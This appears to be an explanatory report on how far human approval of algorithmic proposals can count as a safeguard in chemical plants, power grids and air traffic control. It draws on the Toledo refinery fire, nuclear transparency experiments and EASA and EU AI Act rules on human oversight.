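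Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose the column would overflow 15 minutes after the alarm. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm and 5 to find the cause, and a colleague outside takes 10 to reach a hand valve and close it. The total is 17 minutes, so the operator's response cannot be credited as a safeguard, even if everyone works well. If the operator could close the valve from the control room in 1 minute, the total would be 8 minutes, within the 15 available.

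The alarm must also be specific to this hazard, and the operator needs a written procedure and practice in using it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* says a valid layer of protection must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable.

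An operator who approves an algorithm's proposal would struggle to pass these tests. HSE's definition of a safety alarm function includes a sensor, an alarm, an operator response and equipment to carry out the response. A request to approve a higher feed rate comes without an alarm to warn the operator of a problem. Plant managers could instead argue that approval prevents some demands, but they would then have to measure how many wrong proposals operators catch.

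### When the algorithm also feeds the display

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Control room operators commonly rely on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or have other demands on their time, and HSE (2016) warned that an operator in either situation is not an independent layer.

Suppose an algorithm estimates the column's level from the flows in and out, and the feed meter reads 100 tonnes an hour when the true flow is 110. The outflow is 100, so the estimate stays at 50 percent while the column gains 10 tonnes an hour. If the column has room for another 40 tonnes, it will overflow in four hours. The operator's screen and the level alarm both use the same estimate, so the alarm stays silent. The algorithm then proposes a higher feed rate. The operator checks the level on the screen, sees nothing wrong and approves the increase.

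This operator has plenty of time and follows the procedure, but has close to zero chance of catching the error. If every demand on the column came from such an error, the operator would get no credit for reducing risk, and overflows would happen once in 2,000 years. Sharing a sensor with the shutdown system is much worse, even if only one demand in ten comes from a fault in that sensor.

| What the faulty sensor feeds | Average time between overflows |
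|---|---|
| The process controller only | 20,000 years |
| The process controller and the alarm | About 10,500 years |
| The process controller, the alarm and the shutdown system | About 100 years |

In the last row, one demand in ten leads to an overflow because no layer acts. The plant's staff would believe they had a 20,000-year design.

A separate level sensor with its own alarm would restore much of the operator's credit as a safeguard. An ecological display, which shows the physical limits of the process, could also plot the flows against that sensor's readings so that the operator could see the missing 10 tonnes an hour.

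### How many alarms a person can handle

Three documents guide most alarm systems. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that own industrial plants. All three are meant to keep alarms few and useful enough for a person to act on each one.

The usual definition of an alarm flood is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. At that rate an operator has about a minute per alarm, roughly as long as the air traffic controller had to check a turn. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time, averaged over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191 calls 20 to 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset "hard to cope with" and says that more than 100 will very likely make the operator abandon the alarm system.

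Software can remove many alarms without hiding a problem. A level that wobbles between 79 and 81 percent could set off an 80 percent alarm dozens of times. With a deadband, the alarm clears only when the level falls below, say, 77 percent, so it sounds once. A short delay before the alarm sounds can keep brief spikes from setting it off. Software can also suppress alarms from equipment that is already shut down, or let the operator "shelve" an alarm for a limited time.

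### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. One operator's console received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident, an average of one every 12 seconds, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

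A leak that morning had forced some units to shut down, and the rest became unstable. At 5:41 p.m. a control room operator opened a valve that sent liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, to a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. An operator had temporarily shelved the tower's two high-level alarms.

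The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The control room did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes. The brothers released naphtha onto the ground while draining the drum, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46. The valve stayed open until 7:04.

The console's most frequent alarm was a strong clue. It indicated high flow into the drum from the part of the refinery where the tower was, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Six alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 activations between 5:30 and 6:45, so deadbands and delays could have removed many repeats.

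The refinery had counted an operator's response to high-level alarms as a safeguard. The operators had 36 minutes between the drum's first alarm and the fire, which looks like enough time in a calculation. But they had no written procedure for a high level in the drum, and the flood of alarms left them little attention for finding the source. An algorithm that needed their approval that evening would have added to the demands on their attention.

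The automatic safeguards were in the wrong place to stop the tower from overflowing. Its relief valves protected it from high pressure, and the furnaces' shutdown systems could act only after liquid was already in the fuel gas pipes. An earlier design would have closed the naphtha valve automatically when the tower's level was high. The designers may have deleted this feature because their layer of protection analysis did not require it. A project comment described it as "good design, not IPL", meaning that it did not count as an independent protection layer. The CSB concluded that an automatic closure would have stopped the overflow.

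The console met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022, but monthly averages hid the danger. It averaged about 9 alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254 an hour on the day itself. The target allows alarm floods for 1% of a month, or 7.2 hours, so operators could spend most of a shift in flood without the plant missing it. The CSB asked the standard's publisher to add targets for individual floods. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the publisher had agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. The refinery told the CSB that it now measures alarm floods every day as well as every month.

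The refinery has also added an alarm that sounds when the drum's two level instruments disagree by more than 10 percent. One instrument assumes the liquid is mostly water, so a mismatch suggests that the drum contains naphtha. The operators no longer have to notice the mismatch themselves during a flood.

### Transparency experiments with nuclear operators

Operators may check automation better if they can see what it is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear plant.

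The first two experiments covered automation of individual components, such as process controllers, interlocks and automatic protections. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component concerned and had extra displays for closer monitoring. The second experiment also tested spoken messages that described either what the automation had done or what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting the whole plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when needed. In the version without transparency, operators had to work out what was happening from plant measurements. The transparent version added two separate displays of the software's current step, past and planned actions, and alerts. A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator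 Performance*, gives the results in more detail.

| Measure | Components automated (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole procedure automated (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster with transparency | No clear benefit |
| Detecting process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Awareness of the situation | Better only in experiment 2, when messages gave the cause | No difference |

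In the third experiment, operators with the extra displays also checked the plant's information less often. They may have been watching the software instead, much as pilots in the NASA study opened fewer weather broadcasts once the software showed them a probability.

The experiments do not show why, because the third changed the kind of automation, the task and the position of the information at the same time. Transparency might have helped if the software's actions had appeared beside the pumps and valves they affected. The awareness result in the second experiment is also weaker than it looks, because operators rated their own awareness and may have been reporting how confident they felt.

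Van de Merwe and colleagues found a more favourable trend across 17 experiments. In one study, people who saw more of the software's reasoning accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, which is what an approval step needs. A similar study also found more correct decisions. But more than half of the 17 experiments had military settings, and 12 used participants who were not experts in the task. The nuclear results are better evidence for a plant that wants to hand whole procedures to software.

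*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) warns that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. Hiding what the automation does can also be dangerous. A system on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down without alerting the pilots. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the system, and the pilots tried to counteract automation they did not understand.

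For learning systems, Skraaning and colleagues suggest a compromise in which operators get a simplified rationale for what the software does. This could help an operator understand why a pump has started, but would not replace an independent measurement.

### How people supervised a learning algorithm

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how a chemical plant handed control of a distillation column to a reinforcement-learning algorithm in stages. The algorithm first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves, while engineers used the plant's data and the operators' knowledge to improve the algorithm. It controlled the two valves directly only after this stage.

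The second step was a temporary form of management by consent, used to find out whether the algorithm was good enough to run without consent. Yokogawa (2023) announced the algorithm's regular use after it had controlled the column for almost a year.

During the first 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the algorithm, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Their concern was reasonable, since an unfamiliar move can be clever or wrong. But phoning for permission takes time, so a plant should decide in advance who may stop the algorithm and on what grounds.

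Plant staff said they were not worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the algorithm and return to normal control. For these two valves, normal control meant setting them by hand, so the fallback depends on a skill that operators now seldom use. Regular practice at running the column by hand would help them keep that skill.

According to Yokogawa, the algorithm cut steam use by 40 percent and holds the level within 5 percentage points of its target. Staff now feel comfortable with it, and one put its reliability at 100 percent. These accounts come from a supplier and a satisfied customer. A few years without trouble are good evidence that the algorithm works in ordinary conditions, but little evidence about failures that might occur once in several decades, for which the plant relies on its safety instrumentation.

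### Assistants for power-grid operators

Grid operators have to prepare for failures before they happen. Suppose two parallel power lines each carry 600 megawatts and can each carry 900. If one fails, most of its load shifts almost at once to the other, which then has to carry about 1,200. Operators look for such weak points with contingency analysis, in which software simulates the loss of each line or generator in turn. An AI assistant might propose producing 300 megawatts less at one end of the lines and 300 more at the other, so that either line could carry the full load alone.

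*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment with an assistant of this kind, called ACAT. Each participant had to identify a problem in a simulated grid, choose actions and carry them out. One console represented the live system, and the other ran in "study mode", which showed displays from both ACAT and the grid simulator so participants could explore solutions before committing to one. Some trials included ACAT, and the researchers measured performance, trust and the participants' opinions of its recommendations.

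Study mode is a better basis for consent than a written reason, because an operator can see what the proposal would do to every line. But it has the same weakness as the distillation column's display. If the grid model lists a switch as closed when it is open, both the recommendation and the test of it may be wrong. The experiment also had one person do a job that a team shares in real control rooms, where other members might know that the switch is open.

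Developers of assistants for nuclear plants have divided the work in a similar way. Skraaning and colleagues describe systems at Idaho National Laboratory that diagnose faults and recommend actions but leave it to the operator to act.

### Why a plant can stop and an aircraft cannot

When a plant operator rejects a new setpoint, the plant usually keeps running at the old one, but an air traffic controller who rejects a proposed turn still has to find another way to separate two converging aircraft.

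| | Chemical plant | Power grid | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a rejected proposal | Usually keeps running at its present setpoint | Stays exposed to the next failure | The aircraft keep converging |
| Last automatic protection | Shuts down the process or relieves pressure | Disconnects the overloaded line, which shifts power to other lines | Tells the pilots to climb or descend |
| Stopping everything | Usually possible, at a cost | Causes a blackout | Impossible |

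This changes the algorithm error rate below which human review does harm. The earlier threshold of one wrong proposal in 3,000 was based on the assumption that one in 500 of the supervisor's own solutions was dangerous. If keeping the old setpoint is dangerous only once in 50,000 times, the threshold falls to about one wrong proposal in 300,000.

The advantage disappears when the plant is already in trouble, because the old setpoint may be part of the problem. Operators may also hesitate to stop a plant that is expensive to restart, whereas an automatic shutdown does not depend on anyone's willingness to lose production. The CSB listed the failure to shut down the unit or put it into a holding mode among the contributing causes at Toledo. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the same mistake in a 1994 accident, when staff tried to keep a unit running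 while too many alarms sounded and the display showed a closed valve as open.

A plant can meet its safety target without counting its operators' approval as a safeguard, provided that the shutdown system is good enough and independent of the algorithm. Air traffic control has no such shutdown system. A centre that let an algorithm choose clearances would therefore have to get more of its safety from the algorithm, independent conflict checks or the controller, and would need measured failure rates for whichever it relied on.

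## What aviation regulators require of the human role

A European air traffic centre that wants software to resolve conflicts between aircraft must already argue that traffic will remain as safe as before. The binding rules don't specify how much of that argument can rest on a controller's approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which prepares the EU's aviation safety rules, is still drafting AI rules that deal with the human role directly.

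### Who decides at each level

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have, according to a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of draft guidance from June 2026, reports that the guidance splits the levels further. At Level 0, software gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.

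The table places a conflict-resolution tool at each higher level. The tools and the evidence are illustrations, not EASA's wording.

| Level | Who decides | Example | What the centre would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The controller | Shades headings that lead to a conflict | The shading is right, or warns of doubtful data |
| 1B, decision support | The controller | Proposes turning aircraft A right 20 degrees | Controllers reject unsafe turns and find safe replacements |
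| 2A, cooperation | The software, within the controller's goal | Sends the turn by data link unless the controller vetoes it | Controllers can notice, understand and stop a wrong turn in time |
| 2B, collaboration | Both, towards a shared goal | Divides the conflicts with the controller as traffic changes | Each conflict always has one clear owner |
| 3A, advanced automation | The software, with a person on call | Runs a quiet night sector and alerts someone if it needs help | The alert comes early enough for a person to act |
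| 3B, advanced automation | The software alone | Resolves conflicts with nobody on call | The software and its automatic safeguards are safe enough by themselves |

Most of the approvals in the experiments belong at Level 1B, where software proposes a turn and the controller decides. But EASA's description of Level 2 covers automatic decisions or actions. A tool that sends the turn to the cockpit when the controller presses a key could arguably fit either level, because the controller makes the decision and the software carries it out. Whichever level the regulator chooses, the centre would be wise to show that the transmitted clearance matches the approved one.

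The scale also covers only AI. According to the blog, EASA separates AI from traditional programs in which engineers write every rule by hand. Maastricht's ARGOS relies on hand-built heuristics, so it might fall outside the scale even if it sends clearances at night without anyone's approval. Questions about its supervisors would then have to come from the ordinary safety assessment. This distinction seems odd, because a controller has the same minute to judge an unexpected turn however engineers built the software.

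EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the assurance a system needs depends on its safety impact as well as its authority. For air traffic systems, EASA expresses safety impact as a software assurance level, which rises with the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 tool that proposes clearances could therefore need stronger evidence than a Level 2 tool that changes transponder codes.

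### What binds a control centre in late 2026

| Document | Latest known status | Effect on a control centre |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 on air navigation services | In force | Binding: the centre must assess the safety of changes |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published | Guidance, unless EASA makes it a condition for a particular project |
| Proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Comments closed in March 2026; replies pending in September | Draft |
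| Second proposal, adapting the rules for each part of aviation | Planned for early 2026; still to come in September | None yet |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Comments closed in August 2026 | Draft guidance |

EASA's November 2025 proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, with methods and guidance for meeting them. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

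These specifications would not by themselves change the law for a control centre. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link them to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations to be amended, including those on air navigation services and controller licensing.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and EU legislation for 2027. But on 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the second proposal as still to come, and EASA had yet to answer the comments on the first, so the 2027 date for legislation now looks optimistic.

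Before then, concept papers can still become binding on one applicant while remaining optional for everyone else. EASA can impose "special conditions" when existing rules do not cover a new product, and *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says certification projects were already applying the agency's first two concept papers through such conditions.

Proposed Issue 03 is further from becoming law. EASA (2026) calls it an "important vector of exploration" and says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 to the earlier guidance. The blog quotes the paper's warning that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

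### What the drafts ask of displays, overrides and training

In Proposed Issue 03, "operational explainability" means giving users the right information about how a system reached a result, in the right detail and at the right time. "Development explainability" is the deeper technical account that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Mehmeti and colleagues describe EASA as dividing explainability into three categories, one for developers, one for end users, and one for governance and maintenance.

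For the head-on conflict between aircraft A and B, a suitable explanation might give B's level and the distance at which the aircraft will pass. It should appear while the controller can still refuse the turn and find another. Even an explanation with all the necessary facts could be badly timed if it appears in the middle of a radio call.

A designer could also meet this definition with information that does little for safety. The definition concerns how the software reached its result, but controllers in the drone survey and the TAPAS trials cared more about a proposal's consequences. EASA's September paper describes the broader aim of transparency as helping people understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The assumptions, such as B's level, would be the most useful of these to a controller.

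The same paper calls for a "clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". One of its suggested questions for applicants is whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is probably the most useful question in the paper, because regulators can use it to ask for a time budget and a measured detection rate instead of a description of the role.

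An override requires more than a "reject" button. The centre also has to avoid giving the crew contradictory instructions and make clear whether the software is still managing the other aircraft. If the override switches everything to manual, a controller who objects to one turn might suddenly have six conflicts to resolve.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias, so a certificate of attendance is not evidence that a controller will catch wrong proposals. A safety argument should include this limit, and a regulator could ask for results from simulator sessions that include unsafe proposals.

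EASA also suggests asking how the operator will detect worsening performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. "Data drift" means that the incoming data gradually stop resembling the data used to develop the system, for example because airlines start flying a new aircraft type that climbs more slowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes that experienced controllers continually test an AI system and compare its errors across sectors, while engineers find the causes and turn them into technical specifications. This depends on the centre giving controllers time away from traffic.

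### Evidence about the algorithm

Regulators also want evidence about the software itself, independent of the supervisor. The applicant has to define the conditions the software can handle (its operational design domain) and show that testing has covered them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) says EASA requires evidence that this domain contains no safety gaps. The agency suggests, as one approach, dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each.

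The number of boxes grows quickly. Describing an encounter between aircraft A and B takes at least eight numbers: A's speed and climb rate, and B's distance, bearing, heading, speed, relative level and climb rate. Splitting each into ten ranges gives 100 million boxes. A computer that simulates 1,000 encounters a second would need about 28 hours to simulate one encounter per box. A third aircraft adds six more numbers, which raises the total to 100 trillion boxes and the time to about 3,200 years.

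Engineers can reduce the work by merging boxes that behave alike and concentrating on dangerous ones. But according to the blog, EASA accepts that nobody can test every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". A developer who cannot cover the remaining boxes may be tempted to say that the controller will catch any mistakes there. The remaining boxes are likely to be encounters with several aircraft, when a controller has the most to check and the least time.

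### Human oversight at Level 3

Proposed Issue 03 describes two forms of oversight for advanced automation. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system", rather than a person, monitors the automation. According to the blog, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

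A remote controller would find it difficult to resolve conflicts. Suppose software cannot resolve a head-on conflict and alerts the controller three minutes before the aircraft would meet. A 20-degree turn has to start 1.8 minutes before that point, which leaves 72 seconds. Noticing the alert, making the radio call, waiting for the crew to respond and allowing for the slow turn take about 65 seconds. The controller then has about seven seconds to understand a sector they were not watching and choose a clearance. A 45-degree turn could start later, but would give the controller only about 50 more seconds.

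The alert also depends on the software detecting that a controller is needed. If B's reported position is 7.5 miles wrong, the software may detect no conflict and send no alert. A centre that wanted to use remote oversight would have to show how often the system fails without detecting the failure, and could not count the remote controller as a safeguard in those cases.

Oversight delegated to a second system could catch the first system's errors if the second used radar while the first used broadcast positions. Two programs that share data or assumptions about how fast aircraft climb could make the same mistake. With a separate data source, the overseeing system would resemble the independent shutdown system in a plant and would need its own failure rate. It could not stop traffic the way a shutdown system stops a plant, so it would have to issue a safe clearance itself or bring in a person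 early enough to do so.

### When consent could count as verification

EASA's September paper proposes a rule for AI-based tools used by approved organisations. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Aircraft software engineers already follow a similar rule, under which they must qualify a tool that replaces part of their work if nobody verifies its output.

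The rule probably does not cover conflict-resolution software, though a maker might argue that a controller verifies every proposal by consenting to it. EASA's paper distinguishes tools that analyse large data sets from systems that support operations, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by the agency's Southeast Asia representative, Waller, lists AI tools as a separate line of work. Software that proposes turns to a working controller looks much more like a system that supports operations.

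The rule is still useful for judging how much a controller's consent is worth. To verify a turn fully, the controller would have to complete every check described earlier, including what happens if the radio fails, and would need information from outside the software to verify it independently.

To see how good the controller would have to be, suppose a centre can accept one dangerous clearance per million proposals. The more wrong proposals the controller catches, the more often the algorithm can be wrong. The last column shows how many representative test conflicts the algorithm would have to resolve without a dangerous error to demonstrate the required rate with 95 percent confidence.

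| Wrong proposals the controller catches | Highest error rate the algorithm can have | Error-free test conflicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 30% | 1 in 700,000 | 2.1 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A controller who catches 30 percent of errors therefore reduces the testing needed by less than a third. One who catches 99.9 percent would remove nearly all of it, but demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 planted errors with none missed. At the 30-controller centre described earlier, with one error planted per controller every two shifts, each controller would have to work 200 shifts.

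The table also leaves out dangerous solutions that controllers introduce. If they reject 5 percent of sound proposals and one in 100,000 of their replacements is dangerous, those dangerous replacements alone use up half the target.

Human verification is more plausible when people have time and a separate way to calculate the answer. Suppose an AI tool proposes how many sectors a centre should open the next day. Planners could check the whole plan independently by entering it into their existing, approved software and comparing the predicted traffic in every sector with its limit. When an aircraft has to begin a turn within two minutes, an automatic conflict check using separate data is a better candidate than a person to verify the instruction, but the centre would then have to qualify the checker.

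### The safety case for a change

Regulation 2017/373 applies to a new conflict-resolution tool whether or not it uses AI. The provider of air traffic services notifies its regulator of the planned change, and the regulator decides whether to review it. If it does, the provider cannot put the change into service until the regulator approves it.

The assessment has to cover people and procedures as well as equipment. The provider identifies hazards, sets measurable safety criteria, analyses the risks and argues that the changed system will meet the criteria and continue to meet them. It also specifies what it will monitor after the change. One hazard would be a controller approving a turn into another aircraft's path. If the provider assumes that controllers catch 60 percent of such turns, it needs evidence for that figure and a way to check whether it still holds a year later.

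Normally, a system that meets the criteria must be expected to be at least as safe as before. The provider can justify a temporary reduction in safety if later improvements will offset it, or a permanent one if it has other benefits.

"As safe as before" becomes ambiguous when software lets a sector handle more traffic. The number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict grows roughly with the square of the traffic, so the 25 percent gain in DLR's simulations would produce about 56 percent more conflicts. The human and the software together would have to reduce the risk per conflict by 20 percent to keep the risk per flight the same, or by 36 percent to keep the total number of accidents the same. A provider should therefore state which measure it uses before it claims credit for extra capacity.

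EU rules from 2023 also introduced EASA certification for equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart. With certification in place, EASA plans to simplify the safety assessment requirements. Its 2026 safety plan drops a regulatory proposal from 2019 and schedules a new one for 2027, with a decision in 2028. Less duplication would be welcome, but an equipment certificate cannot show how well controllers at a particular centre catch errors. That depends on their traffic, their training and how many suggestions the equipment gives them, so the local assessment still has to cover it.

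A wider revision of the controller licensing rules is on hold, according to the same plan, although the AI proposals could still change licensing.

### The American and British approaches

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concentrates on aircraft. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes AI that is frozen after training from AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

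That last principle is hard to reconcile with EASA's Level 2B, in which a human and an AI system work much like colleagues, sharing goals and an understanding of the situation. The European approach emphasises communication between the two, which matters if they divide the traffic between them. The American approach makes it harder for an organisation to blame a "team member" that cannot be held responsible. A control centre could adopt the European requirements for communication and still name a person or organisation answerable for each decision.

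The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four categories of automation and uses them to group the requirements for the automation and the pilot for each task. Air traffic control could also classify automation by task, since a tool might fall into one category when it predicts a conflict and another when it transmits a turn instruction. A single label for the whole tool would hide which task needs the most evidence.

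The FAA's air traffic organisation assesses the safety of changes to its own operations, with oversight from a separate FAA office. A European control centre usually has to satisfy a regulator outside its own organisation.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) enforces the version of Regulation 2017/373 that the UK kept after leaving the EU, so a British centre would have to make much the same argument about a change. The CAA's AI strategy, published in 2024, uses five principles that the government had set for regulators in general: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. These principles are too broad to determine how many wrong turns a controller must catch. Project Bluebird's tests on a trainee's course could provide evidence about the algorithm, but passing them would not make the supervising controller better at detecting errors.

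### Controllers' bodies and the case for more automation

The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, has long held that controllers must keep overall control and remain active users of automation. Its reasons include the loss of skill described earlier and the question of who takes the blame. Its policy has been that controllers should not be liable for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution, or for relying on inaccurate data they could not check.

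This view is reasonable when a position error puts B in the wrong place on every display. It is harder to defend when the radar clearly shows the problem and the controller approves the turn without looking. It also exposes a contradiction for employers, since a centre cannot count the controller as an independent check in its safety case if the display gives the controller no independent information. The two sides could settle part of this argument in advance by agreeing which errors a controller can realistically detect.

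NATCA, the American controllers' union, has generally supported new equipment if working controllers help design, test and introduce it. It complained that the FAA had excluded it from all three stages of SMART. Involving users early could reveal problems like the one in Borst's experiment, where people accepted advice just to gain control of an aircraft. But consultation does not guarantee safety, because users may favour a clear display that hides a rare error.

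About two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey of aviation professionals expressed reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. The risks they named included performance limits, privacy, liability and security.

Supporters of more automation point to increasingly complex traffic. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, envisages software handling routine tasks while people concentrate on situations too complex for it. Messages between machines would largely replace voice. This would use scarce controllers where they add most, and could prevent many routine slips. But it would also take away the easy conflicts that controllers practise on, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Maastricht's plan to automate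 simple flights first would have the same effect.

EASA's June draft also addresses the complaint that certification accounts for the harm a system might do but not the accidents it might prevent. According to the blog, a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, except where failure could have the most catastrophic effects. An EASA board would judge each case. The idea has merit because delaying a tool that prevents collisions also leads to deaths. But a centre would need strong evidence of the benefit to justify collecting weaker evidence about the software.

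The draft would let developers collect some of that evidence in "shadow operations", where a system processes real traffic without controlling it. This could show how often its proposals are wrong, but not how often a controller would approve them.

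## What the law requires of human oversight in industry

The EU's AI Act applies to air traffic control only through the aviation rules that EASA is still drafting. In industry, it will apply directly to some AI systems, including ones that help run power grids and water supplies. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not define "effectively". Amendments in July 2026 postponed this duty and stopped it from applying directly to machinery.

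### The five abilities in Article 14

Suppose a power company uses AI to choose which districts to disconnect when a line fails, so the remaining lines do not overload. The software acts by itself unless an operator intervenes. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the system's supplier must give the people overseeing it.

| Ability | In the power company's control room | What makes it hard |
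|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the supplier never tested it with two lines out of service | Rare errors give little practice at noticing them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a long run of good choices encourages less checking | People who know about the bias still show it |
| Interpret the output correctly | See that "shed 40 megawatts" would cut off a hospital | The display may share the software's faulty data |
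| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Choose other districts, or reconnect one | The operator needs an alternative in time |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch to a fixed disconnection plan | Stopping the software does not remove the overload |

The clause on automation bias is the weakest. It requires the supplier to help people "remain aware" of the bias, which a page in a training manual might do. Training does not prevent automation bias, so a company could comply without catching any more errors.

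The stopping clause is stronger because it refers to a safe state. A stop button that only switched off the power company's software would leave the lines overloaded, so the supplier has to work out beforehand what should take over, such as a fixed plan or the equipment that disconnects an overloaded line.

Suppliers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the company that uses it. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, that company must also appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The company would therefore have to decide in advance who may stop the system, which was unclear at the Japanese chemical plant with the learning algorithm.

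The only firm number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article sets no minimum number of people, response time or detection rate for industrial systems such as power grids.

### Which industrial systems the duty covers

An industrial AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One is by being a safety component in critical infrastructure. The Austrian regulator RTR's list of such infrastructure consists of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so it does not include chemical plants.

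The other route covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be either such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The product laws include those on pressure equipment, so Article 14 might apply to AI that decides when to relieve the pressure in a chemical plant's vessel.

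Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) redefined. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

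That exception could decide the status of an algorithm that saves steam on a distillation column. Its purpose is economic, but a wrong adjustment could fill the column. The supplier might argue that an independent shutdown system would stop the feed, so a failure of the algorithm alone endangers nobody. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* rest on similar reasoning. In one, a maintenance tool for gas pipelines falls outside the high-risk category partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

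The Commission's examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. But AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A company could describe many control-room tools either way.

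A tool that warns operators of coming outages also falls outside the category, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That reasoning leaves out missed warnings. A grid operator who relies on the tool could miss a problem it does not flag, as air traffic controllers did with an inaccurate conflict aid.

Putting a person between the software and the grid can therefore exempt the software from the law that would have required that person's oversight to be effective. This is odd, because Article 14 treats automation bias as a particular concern in systems that make recommendations. It may still change. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on classification for consultation on 19 May 2026. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes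 the draft as "a narrow gateway" into the high-risk category for infrastructure.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies |
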